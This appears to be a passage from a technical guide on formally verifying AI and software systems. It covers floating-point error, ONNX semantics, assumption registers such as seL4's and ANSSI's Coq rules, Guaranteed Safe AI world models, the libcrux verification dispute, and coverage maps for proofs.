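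A reviewer should worry most about this when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. But an earlier paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), found errors in networks that nobody had tampered with. Jia and Rinard darkened images until MIPVerify could only just certify that no small change would alter the network's answer, then searched for a change that did. They tried 64 images with five implementations of the same calculation in the machine-learning library PyTorch and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 32 of which involved a single fast algorithm with larger rounding errors. Because they chose images that the verifier would only just accept, these figures don't show how often a proof fails in ordinary use.

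### Fixed-point arithmetic, fixed order and error margins

With fixed-point arithmetic, a computer stores every number as a whole multiple of some small unit. Addition is then exact as long as the total isn't too large to store, so the order of the additions no longer matters. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues see this as a possible route to practically sound verification. But the fixed-point network is coarser than the original, so the developer has to check its accuracy again. Switching to fixed-point is probably still worthwhile for a small controller in a car or aircraft.

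Fixing the order of operations lets a system keep using floating-point numbers, but it requires control over the whole deployment environment. *EigenAI* (2026) explains that GPU generations round differently, that mathematical libraries can change the order of additions, and that the deterministic settings in common frameworks cover only some operations. Its solution includes restricting the system to one GPU architecture. *TAO* (2025) notes that eliminating such variation reduces performance and takes engineering effort.

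Badash and colleagues reproduce a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, without changing the GPU. They ran tests to determine the order of operations and the rounding that three generations of NVIDIA chips use for matrix multiplication. Their simulator matched the chips' results bit for bit on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. An auditor who has the weights and knows the type of GPU could use the simulator to help check whether a provider ran the model it advertised. Replaying one answer proves nothing about other inputs, but a verifier could use the same description of the hardware to follow the correct order of operations.

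Another option is to verify the program that does the arithmetic, rather than the ONNX file. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, the largest of which had 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, so they are not ready to verify these programs.

The last option is to prove more than the claim requires and use the difference as an error margin. The toy network's lowest output is -1 and the claim is only that the output stays above -2, so the claim holds for any error smaller than 1. Rounding to single precision never reverses the order of two numbers, so each step of the original bounding argument still holds and the rounding can't make the claim false.

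Larger networks require a bound on the error over all inputs, which is much harder to obtain. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing a safety margin. If a verifier reports that a network is robust to changes of up to 0.1, claiming only 0.09999 isn't guaranteed to leave a large enough margin. A loose verifier can provide a margin by accident. For example, CROWN, an incomplete verifier, couldn't prove robustness for any of the 32 borderline images of digits.

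Valot and colleagues calculate their margin from accuracy requirements. One of their networks estimates an aircraft's weight, and they worked out that its outputs could shift by up to 0.008 before it might miss one of the designer's targets. They then measured the largest shift over 4,288 test samples:

| Number format | Largest shift | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the target processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
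| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. Recording the format as "16-bit" is therefore too vague. The shifts were also only measured on a test set, and Valot and colleagues leave a proof for all inputs to future work. A record that relies on a margin should specify whether the error limit has been proved or only measured.

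For models on large GPUs, margins look more practical than controlling every operation. Whichever remedy a developer chooses, a verifier should come with an explicit statement of what the code that runs the network must do for the proof to hold, as Jia and Rinard advise.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions of the query by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem. For example, the toy network's output is never below -1, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a verifier could return i1 = 1.0001, with the other inputs at 0, which gives an output of -1.0001. One tool could then prove the claim that the output is never below -1 while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.

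Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the input conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, using the processor of the cloud machine that the tool's team chose. If the output also satisfies the query exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported UNSAT loses points. If the output misses by no more than 10^-4, the result goes into a separate class. The tool that produced the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that reported UNSAT don't lose points for this result.

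The input (1, 0, 0) would be in this separate class for the claim about -1, because its output is exactly -1, which is not below -1 but is within the tolerance. A tool that offered this input would get full points even though the claim is true. This is reasonable in a competition, but someone who depends on the claim should treat such a result as unresolved.

Ladner and colleagues concede that the rule can't settle every case. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output may differ from the real-number result that many verifiers reason about. A counterexample very close to the boundary could change class with a different version of ONNX Runtime or a different processor. Fixing the version makes the decision repeatable, but the decision still depends on the implementation.

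### What ONNX leaves undefined

ONNX can't settle these cases because it has no formal semantics. Its versioning rules describe operators as abstract interfaces that "do not imply a specific implementation", which lets hardware makers choose their own fast methods. But Valot and colleagues found that some definitions lack critical details, and that the format doesn't specify what should happen when a result is too large for its number type.

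In 2024 the ONNX community formed a Safety-Related Profile working group (SONNX) to define part of ONNX precisely enough for safety-critical use. Cordeiro and colleagues called it "still embryonic" in January 2025, and Roy and colleagues report that it had not announced a release date as of 2026.

Jenn presented the group's initial results in *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 conference on electronic design. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales and ONERA among the participants and announces two papers from the group's work. One defines operators both as mathematics and as a concrete program, with a proof that the program matches the mathematics. The other does the same for the graphs that connect the operators. The files for the operator paper, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, include C code generated from the verified programs. Engineers could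 use this code as a reference when testing faster implementations.

These files cover only some operators, while *The CAISAR Platform* counted 193 in ONNX. ONNX working groups have to submit their results for approval through ONNX's *working groups* process, so a finished profile would not automatically become part of the standard. For any operator without a precise definition, the record has to name the program and version whose output counts as correct.

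## Recording the assumptions behind a proof

An assumption is a statement that a proof uses without proving it. For example, a developer who chooses ONNX Runtime as the reference for an operator assumes that the product's own code gives the same results. If that is false, the proof is still valid, but it may not apply to the product. A verification record should list every known assumption and give a reason to believe each one, because a verifier does not check them.

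Assumptions fall into four kinds, which need different evidence:

| Kind | Example | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical axiom | Every statement is either true or false | Compare it with a list of axioms that experts consider safe together |
| Statement about the environment | The car in front keeps a constant speed | Observation, experiments and engineering knowledge |
| Limit on inputs | The toy network's inputs lie between 0 and 1 | Check every input while the system runs |
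| Trust in tools and hardware | The processor adds numbers as its manual describes | Tests, a second tool or the supplier's evidence |

Only some of these assumptions appear in the files. The toy network's VNN-LIB query contains the limits on its inputs but not the assumption about the processor, so someone has to think of that one and write it down.

### How contradictory assumptions prove anything

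Suppose one engineer working on the car-following system assumes that the distance sensor never reports less than 5 metres. Another assumes that the sensor will eventually break and then report 0. Each assumption might pass review on its own, but they contradict each other, and a proof that uses both can reach any conclusion.

The first assumption implies that "the sensor never reports less than 5 metres, or the car never crashes", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. The second assumption makes the part about the sensor false, so the car never crashes. This argument doesn't mention the brakes, and the same steps would also prove that the car always crashes.

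A proof assistant accepts such a proof because every step is valid. The author may miss the problem too, especially if a program found the proof by searching for any route to the goal.

*Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI wrote with the research institute Inria, has rules to prevent this. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and Coq is the former name of the proof assistant Rocq.

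### The French rules on axioms and hypotheses

ANSSI divides assumptions into axioms and hypotheses. An axiom is a statement that Coq's logic can't prove, such as the principle that every statement is either true or false. A hypothesis is a statement that the developers could define or prove in Coq but have left outside their model, such as how the product's surroundings behave. Coq treats both the same way, so a person has to sort them. The evaluator finds them by running `Print Assumptions` on each key theorem. The command lists everything the theorem uses that has no definition or proof.

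ANSSI allows developers to use only the axioms in the logic modules of Coq's standard library, and requires them to list the ones they use. It also bans one command-line option because it makes Coq's logic inconsistent with some of the library's axioms.

Developers have to provide a model of the hypotheses, meaning a set of concrete objects for which all the hypotheses are true. Contradictory hypotheses can't have a model, so one model is enough to rule out a contradiction.

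ANSSI illustrates this with a system of capabilities, which are tokens that permit their holder to perform certain actions. An operation called `merge` combines two tokens into one. The hypotheses are that the order and grouping of merges make no difference, that a merged token permits every action that either original permitted, and that it permits no others. The real system is probably complicated, but a simple model satisfies all of these hypotheses. In the model, tokens and actions are natural numbers, a token permits every action up to its own number, and `merge` picks the larger token. Merging tokens 3 and 5 gives token 5, which permits action 4, as one of the originals did, but not action 6, which neither original permitted.

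The published example contains a small mistake. For the hypothesis that merging adds no new permissions, the developers need to prove that if both tokens are smaller than the action, the larger of them is too. ANSSI reversed the inequalities and wrote that if both tokens are larger than the action, the larger one is too, which is true but isn't the hypothesis. If developers group their hypotheses in one of three ways that ANSSI recommends, Coq can catch such a mismatch by checking the model against them. It can't do this for hypotheses that developers declare one by one outside such a group.

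The developers need separate evidence that each hypothesis is true of the real product, because a model of the hypotheses shows only that they are consistent. For example, "The car in front keeps a constant speed" has a model but is false on most roads.

Definitions can cause the same problem as contradictory hypotheses. ANSSI gives the example of a type of tree in which every tree contains two smaller trees. Nobody can build such a tree without a smallest one to start from, so any statement about "every tree" is trivially true. Developers have to prove that each type they define has at least one member, or justify in depth why they haven't. For the toy network, the same kind of test is to remove the output assertion from the query and check that the answer is SAT.

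### What seL4's developers assume

The best-known public list of assumptions belongs to seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that the kernel's C code meets its specification, and for some processors they extended the proof to the compiled program. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives seven assumptions:

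| Subject | What the proofs take for granted |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of hand-written code for ARM processors, or a similar amount for others, are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The assembly code handles caches and address translation correctly, without side effects on the kernel |
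| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel correctly and put it into a consistent initial state |
| Virtual memory | The developers found all the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs |
| Direct memory access (DMA) | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or don't misbehave |
| Side channels | The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak |

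The developers also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly. They consider each very unlikely to be false, and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the seven assumptions instead.

The DMA assumption creates work for anyone who builds a product on seL4. An ordinary driver runs as a user program and can't break the kernel's security. But a device with direct memory access (DMA) could overwrite the kernel, so its driver has to be verified too. A company that adds an unverified driver for such a device can no longer rely on the kernel's proof, even if it hasn't changed the kernel.

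The developers state that the assumption about side channels is false. Their hardware model leaves out timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The proof of confidentiality therefore covers only the channels in the model. The proofs that the kernel works correctly and protects data from unauthorised changes are unaffected because they don't use the assumption. Sison (2026) describes work to prove that seL4 also limits leaks through timing if the hardware meets stated requirements. This would replace the false assumption with requirements that chip designers could try to meet.

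seL4's developers argue that assumptions are not in themselves limitations, because a complete list greatly reduces the work of deciding whether to trust a system. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on what proofs are worth to users, quote a 2009 explanation that the seL4 proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". A reviewer can concentrate on the roughly 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code, and on the hardware and drivers. The seL4 developers review those lines by hand, and the seL4 project also tests code that the proof leaves as an assumption, such as the interfaces to caches.

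This argument depends on the list being complete, which no proof can establish. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer attacks, in which a program repeatedly accesses some memory cells to change nearby ones that it never writes to. Formal models had relied on the assumption that a cell changes only when a program writes to it, which was so natural that it stayed implicit. A general entry such as "the hardware works as the model predicts" covers row-hammer, but wouldn't have prompted a reviewer to look for the attack before it was discovered. Specific entries are more useful, though they make it easier to leave something out. It is probably sensible to include both, and to date the list so that readers can tell which attacks were known when it was written.

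Murray and van Oorschot also warn that users may treat a list of assumptions like the fine print of an insurance policy. In February 2018, a Google search returned over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explains in its FAQ why the proofs do not guarantee this.

### Sensors, surroundings and other people

A proof about an AI system that acts in the physical world usually needs more assumptions about the environment than a proof about a kernel does. In the car-following example, the safety claim depends on the distance sensor as well as the scaling code. If the sensor can overstate the gap by 3 metres, a car that starts braking at a reported 12 metres may be only 9 metres behind, which is less than the 10 metres it needs at a closing speed of 10 metres per second.

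Checking that the reading is in range would not catch this, because 12 metres is a normal reading. The developer could prove a stronger property that allows for errors of up to 3 metres, but the proof would then assume that the error never exceeds 3 metres. Someone has to support that assumption with measurements, including measurements in rain and fog if the car will drive in them.

Some assumptions concern how the verifier prepares the query. The tool PICID first simplifies the network and the property, and Isac and colleagues point out that its certificates don't cover this step. A record that relies on such a certificate should list the correctness of the simplification as an assumption.

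Assumptions about people, such as that the driver in front will keep a constant speed, are harder to support. If that driver brakes as hard as the car behind, the closing speed stays at 10 metres per second, and at motorway speeds a 12-metre gap disappears in 1.2 seconds.

One remedy is to prove the claim for every way the driver in front might brake, up to that strength. If the front car is travelling at 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres to stop, while the car behind, at 30 metres per second, needs 90. The required gap is then 50 metres instead of 10. Nobody has to predict what the driver in front will do, but the car behind has to keep much further back, and the proof still doesn't cover a front car that hits a wall and stops more sharply than any brakes would allow.

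Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, writes that engineers validate a vehicle under particular conditions, and that once on the road it has to keep checking whether those conditions hold. If visibility gets worse, the vehicle has to detect the change and work out what that means for safe operation. Many modern AI systems contain a learned model of their surroundings, but Zou notes that operational assumptions and limits on uncertainty often remain outside that model. In that case, a developer can't list the assumptions simply by inspecting the model.

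### Guaranteed Safe AI and its world models

The toy network's property relates inputs to outputs. A claim that nobody gets hurt relates outputs to what happens in the world, so proving it requires a mathematical description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with such a description, called a world model. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always complies, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

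This makes the world model one very large assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building it from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4 someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 again needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. For human behaviour, they suggest the approach used above for the driver in front, in which the verifier must cover every behaviour in a set instead of predicting one.

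They also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the system is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the real system is safe for those steps with probability at least (1 - ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, which take less than two minutes at ten steps per second, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The proof can't supply the value of ε, so somebody still has to justify it.

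Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can validate such models for the threats that matter most. He points out that formal verification of the Perseverance Mars lander's software ruled out certain bugs in the code, but didn't cover the landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

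Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state in enormous detail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model only moves the problem because the developer then has to convince people that the model matches reality. He suggests the developer might do better to spend that time analysing the threats directly.

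Nora Ammann, who now directs a research programme based on these ideas, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a body. This check would reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. The check also covers only infection. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, so a claim that the sequence is harmless would need further assumptions.

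In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another supporter of the approach, says that his proposal for DNA machines was much more modest. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a verified gatekeeper would stop the machine from making anything else. This is far easier to prove because the proof relies on the board's judgement that the listed sequences are safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but not to trust it. If nobody can estimate how often the model is wrong, the final figure for safety means little. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But such a model might exist only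 inside the AI system, where no reviewer could inspect it.

Ammann concedes that the approach suits areas with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and is a poor fit for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. This restriction removes much of the disagreement about feasibility, but also many of the uses that worry the critics. She proposes monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. One commenter, who attended the workshop where the original paper took shape, calls monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The criticism of the word "guarantee" is fair, but monitoring is still useful because the proof only covers what happens if the model is right, and a monitor can detect signs that it is wrong.

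### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. Its original plan, from 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

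In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains why the plan changed. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority.

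In December 2026 ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each verified system. This should be a good test of whether the stated assumptions are complete, because an attacker has reason to look for assumptions the team forgot to state.

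The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann still hopes to extend it to energy, transport and medical devices. The change of plan means that the most disputed claim, that someone can validate a model of an open setting, probably won't be tested for some time. It doesn't show that world models fail, since ARIA gives other reasons for the change. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, and the programme is funding tools to help people audit them.

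### What an assumption register contains

An assumption register is a table with one row for each assumption. For the toy network, the row for the input limits might look like this, turned on its side to fit the page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact statement | Whenever the network runs, i1, i2 and i3 are each at least 0 and at most 1 |
| Kind | Limit on inputs |
| Justification | The sensor supplier's data sheet and a test of the input code |
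| Owner | Lead engineer for sensors |
| Monitoring | The software checks all three inputs before every run, logs violations and switches to a backup controller |
| What fails if it is false | The claim that the output stays above -2. With i1 = 2 and the other inputs at 0, the output is -2 |

The statement of an assumption has to be exact enough that someone could find it false. A programmer who reads "The sensors work normally" doesn't know what to check. The justification for the assumption should make clear whether it rests on a proof, a test or someone's judgement, and link to the evidence.

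The owner is the person who has to act when something changes, for example when the company buys a different sensor. This is often someone outside the team that wrote the proof, as with seL4's assumption about drivers. Software can't monitor every assumption. For example, it can't detect a timing channel that nobody has discovered. For such assumptions, the register should give the date of the next review instead.

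Forcing readings to satisfy the assumption can hide a broken sensor. Suppose the input code replaced every reading above 1 with 1. The assumption would then always hold for the network, and the output would stay above -2. But if a broken sensor reported 2, the network would act on a wrong number without anyone knowing. Software that limits readings this way should also log each time it does so.

The last field needs careful work because a proof may need weaker assumptions than the query states. The toy network's v2 is never negative, so the output can reach -2 only if v1 reaches 2, which requires i1 to exceed i2 by at least 2. The claim therefore holds whenever i1 - i2 is below 2, whatever the value of i3. If the log shows that i3 was 1.4 for an hour, the sensor needs repair, but that reading does not affect this claim.

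Nobody could work out by hand which input limits a result depends on in a larger network, but a verifier might help. Isac and colleagues describe how, to speed up its search, PICID analyses its own proofs to find which limits each one used. A similar analysis could give reviewers a list of the input limits behind a result, much as `Print Assumptions` lists the assumptions behind a Coq proof. The list might include more than the claim needs, though. For example, the published proof for the toy network uses the lower limit on i3 in the case where v1 is active.

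## Recording which parts of the system the proof covers

A coverage map lists every component of the deployed system and records whether each one is proved, tested or simply trusted. It overlaps with an assumption register, which starts from the proof instead of the system. For example, seL4's list of assumptions also names the code that its proof leaves out. But going through the system component by component makes it easier to notice parts that nobody had thought about.

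Even one sentence on what a proof covers can be useful. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI tool that writes proofs for existing code, and states that its proofs for one library cover the portable version but not the SIMD versions, which use special processor instructions to handle several numbers at once. Someone whose server runs a SIMD version can then tell that the proofs don't cover their code, which they couldn't have learned from the label "formally verified" alone.

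### The libcrux case

The best-documented example of such a label comes from libcrux, a cryptographic library developed by the company Cryspen and used by the messaging app Signal, among others. In early 2025, its package listing, Lib.rs' *libcrux*, described it as "the formally verified crypto library". In June 2026, Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a new company, CE Labs, and kept the verification tools, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026). Some sources now use the name CE Labs for events before the split.

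*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs, and four were in the formal specifications and proofs. Kobeissi benefits if customers lose confidence in Cryspen, because his consultancy, Symbolic Software, sells security audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. But the firm's posts give the exact lines of code for most of the bugs, which makes them easy to check, and Cryspen has fixed several. Cryspen's advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26*, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs.

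One of the nine caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys that protect a conversation. The ratchet agrees on secret keys using ML-KEM, a standard method that should resist quantum computers. Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* explains that a program can compute the first part of an ML-KEM ciphertext before it has the other person's whole key. The program therefore has to save its intermediate numbers for the second step. In Signal's *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5* (2025), a copy of the ratchet's code, the function for the first step returns 2,080 bytes of saved state, which the function for the second step reads.

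A number stored in two bytes can have either byte first, a choice called endianness. If one function writes the number 1 with the low-order byte first and another reads it as if the high-order byte came first, the second function gets 256. The versions of libcrux for different processors handled byte order inconsistently. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, users of several operating systems had decryption failures until a fix arrived.

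The conditions in Signal's code help explain how a proof can miss a byte-order error. They require the saved state to be 2,080 bytes long, and it is that long even when the bytes are in the wrong order. The code also includes a test that runs all the steps and compares the two secrets, but running it on one machine doesn't test the versions for other processors.

### A specification that was wrong

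One of the four bugs on the proof side was in the specification of ML-KEM. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits. Decompression scales a compressed number y back up by computing 3329 × y / 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so a program first adds half the divisor. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) shows that the specification added the wrong number:

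```
correct:        (3329*y + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d
specification:  (3329*y + 1664)    / 2^d
```

The number 1,664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and someone had apparently copied it from there. With d = 1 and y = 0, the correct formula gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software writes that the formula and the specification disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is true for four of the values, but for d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

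The program used the correct formula, so the mistake didn't affect users. But it shows that nobody had completed the proof that the program matched this specification, which would have failed because the two compute different numbers. The build "admitted" the module that contained the proof, meaning the prover accepted its statements without checking them. The project's status file listed the module as fully verified.

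A false lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit survived in a similar way. The status file listed its module as verified for correctness, but a comment at the top of the source file gave the status as "Lax", and the default build settings skipped the proof because it was slow. A coverage map maintained by hand can easily stop matching the build like this, so it is safer to generate the map from the build's settings and logs.

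Counting verified modules can also mislead. For ML-DSA, a signature scheme in the same library, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) found 27 modules on the verified list, including arithmetic and encoding, but the top-level code for signing and checking signatures was on the admitted list. Two of the nine bugs were in the code that decides whether a signature is valid.

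Sometimes documentation shows which parts of a system are verified, but the gaps are easy to miss. Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) lists a portable version of the ML-KEM package that runs on any processor, and versions for Intel's AVX2 and ARM's Neon instructions. It then describes the portable and AVX2 code for several operations as formally verified. It doesn't mention Neon again, although most phones have ARM processors. A coverage map should include a row for Neon marked "none".

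### The developer's account

Bhargavan (2026), who co-founded Cryspen and now runs it, gives the company's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He writes that its proofs cover only some modules, that users must still trust the compilers and verification tools, and that libcrux is a pre-release library whose users should contact the developers before using it. He admits that he introduced one of the bugs, in fallback code for processors that lack a particular instruction. His test machines had the instruction, so they never ran the fallback.

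He also describes the record of HACL*, an older verified library that supplies some of libcrux's code. It contains 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. In nine years, its developers found bugs in the specifications twice, but users more often found bugs in the stubs, for example in code that handles endianness. The stubs make up just over 1% of the code, so knowing where they are saves a reviewer a lot of work.

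Bhargavan's statement that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" may be literally true, because the three of the four proof-side bugs that Symbolic Software cited in reply were errors in specifications and proofs rather than in the running program. But a customer would assume from the statement that the specifications were right and that someone had checked the proofs. Bhargavan also writes that every change to the code must pass verification again. Symbolic Software found no script in the repository that turned on the slow proofs, so a change could pass this step without anyone checking those proofs.

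Independent evidence suggests that the ML-KEM code works well. In *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* (bshastry, 2026), a security tester reports about ten million runs that compared libcrux with other implementations and found no differences. The dispute is mainly about what the label led people to believe.

### Five kinds of gap and how to find them

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types. The table follows Red Sky Alliance's description of them, with an example of each from libcrux or hpke-rs and a hypothetical equivalent in an AI system:

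| Type of failure | Example | Equivalent in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a particular processor differs from the model in the proof | The fallback code corrupted results on some ARM machines | A GPU routine rounds differently from the network in the proof |
| Code that calls a verified component omits a check | A message counter returned to zero and reused values that must be unique | The program ignores an error from a verified output filter |
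| The specification leaves out a rule that users need | Anyone could turn a valid signature into a second valid one | The property limits each action but not the total |
| Code that joins verified parts contains a mistake | A check looked at the previous row's count instead of the current one | The program passes two inputs in the wrong order |
| The specification or proof is wrong | Decompression added 1,664 | The formal property uses the wrong scale |

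The same gaps can occur in the outer parts of a system. Researchers had worked on verifying Bertie, Cryspen's implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) found that Bertie's client never checked whether a server's certificate came from a trusted authority or matched the site's name. An impostor with a self-made certificate could therefore pose as any website, even if every proof about the rest of the protocol was correct.

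Kobeissi's audit method has four steps and needs only a text editor and command-line tools. The reviewer first searches the code for markers that exclude functions from verification, and the build scripts for modules that the prover admits, meaning it accepts them without proof. The reviewer then compares the formal specification with the published standard, especially constants, bounds and required steps. The third step is to confirm that the build sends the proofs to the prover, and the fourth is to compare the public claims with what the build does. This wouldn't find every bug, but searching for admitted modules takes so little effort that reviewers have little reason to skip it.

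The record should also include any tools that translate code. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) convert Rust programs into Lean, and AI systems then prove properties of the result. Lean checks the proofs, but they are about the converted program. If the converter changes what the program does, the proven properties may not hold for the original. Kobeissi (2026) argues in *Verification Facade* that hax, the converter Cryspen uses, leaves gaps of this kind.

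### What Amazon does differently

Kobeissi finds the same types of failure in libcrux and Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects manage them differently. Red Sky Alliance reports that Amazon explicitly limits its claims to portions of its library, checks the proofs automatically at every code change, and keeps a machine-readable list of what it has verified on which platforms. If a programmer breaks a proof, the automatic check fails, and the programmer has to deal with it.

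Amazon's code can still contain mistakes. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), a conference talk announcement, describes a case where the chosen verification approach missed a problem in mlkem-native, which Amazon's library uses. Amazon also has far more money for running slow proofs than Cryspen, which describes itself as a small team, but a small team can still publish an accurate list. An entry that reads "proof exists, last checked in March" is much better than an unexplained "yes".

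### Where bugs in verified systems tend to be

An earlier study reached similar conclusions about a different kind of software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
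|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified program and the operating system | 11 | Verdi removed its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash could lose data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, a build tool reported every program as verified |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

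Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for mistakes in the verified protocols, because protocols are hard to get right. They found none. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and do more, but the result is still good evidence that the proofs worked. The interface code where most of the bugs were is usually only a few hundred lines long.

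One of the 11 bugs shows why a map has to list properties as well as components. Verdi's developers generated a function from verified code, and the proof covered the function's answers but not its memory use. The function returned correct answers, but it ran out of memory and crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

Fonseca and colleagues also tested coverage by breaking programs on purpose. They changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the code that recognises repeated requests, and the proof still passed. The developers replied that they had known about this and didn't consider it a bug, but they added a comment explaining what the specification leaves out. A reviewer can test any verified program the same way by disabling a safety feature and rerunning the proof. If the proof still passes, it doesn't cover that feature.

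### A coverage map for an AI system

A proof often covers only a small part of an AI system, and a mistake in the surrounding code can cause harm even when the proof is correct, as with the wrong scale in the car-following example.

The following map describes an imaginary shop that uses a language model to answer customers' emails and pay refunds. The shop claims that the total refund for an order never exceeds the price the customer paid.

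| Component | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing: reads the email and looks up the order | Tests | It finds the wrong price |
| Language model: decides whether to offer a refund, and how much | Accuracy on 2,000 past emails | It offers refunds to people who aren't entitled to them |
| Output handling: turns the model's answer into a payment request | Tests | It reads 10.00 as 1,000 |
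| Limit checker: approves or rejects the request | Proof that approved refunds never exceed the price it receives | It receives the wrong price |
| Tool call: sends the request to the payment company | Tests | It gets no reply, tries again and pays twice |
| Fallback code: takes over when the checker is unavailable | None | It pays refunds without a limit |
| Compiler, operating system and payment company | Trust | They don't work as documented |

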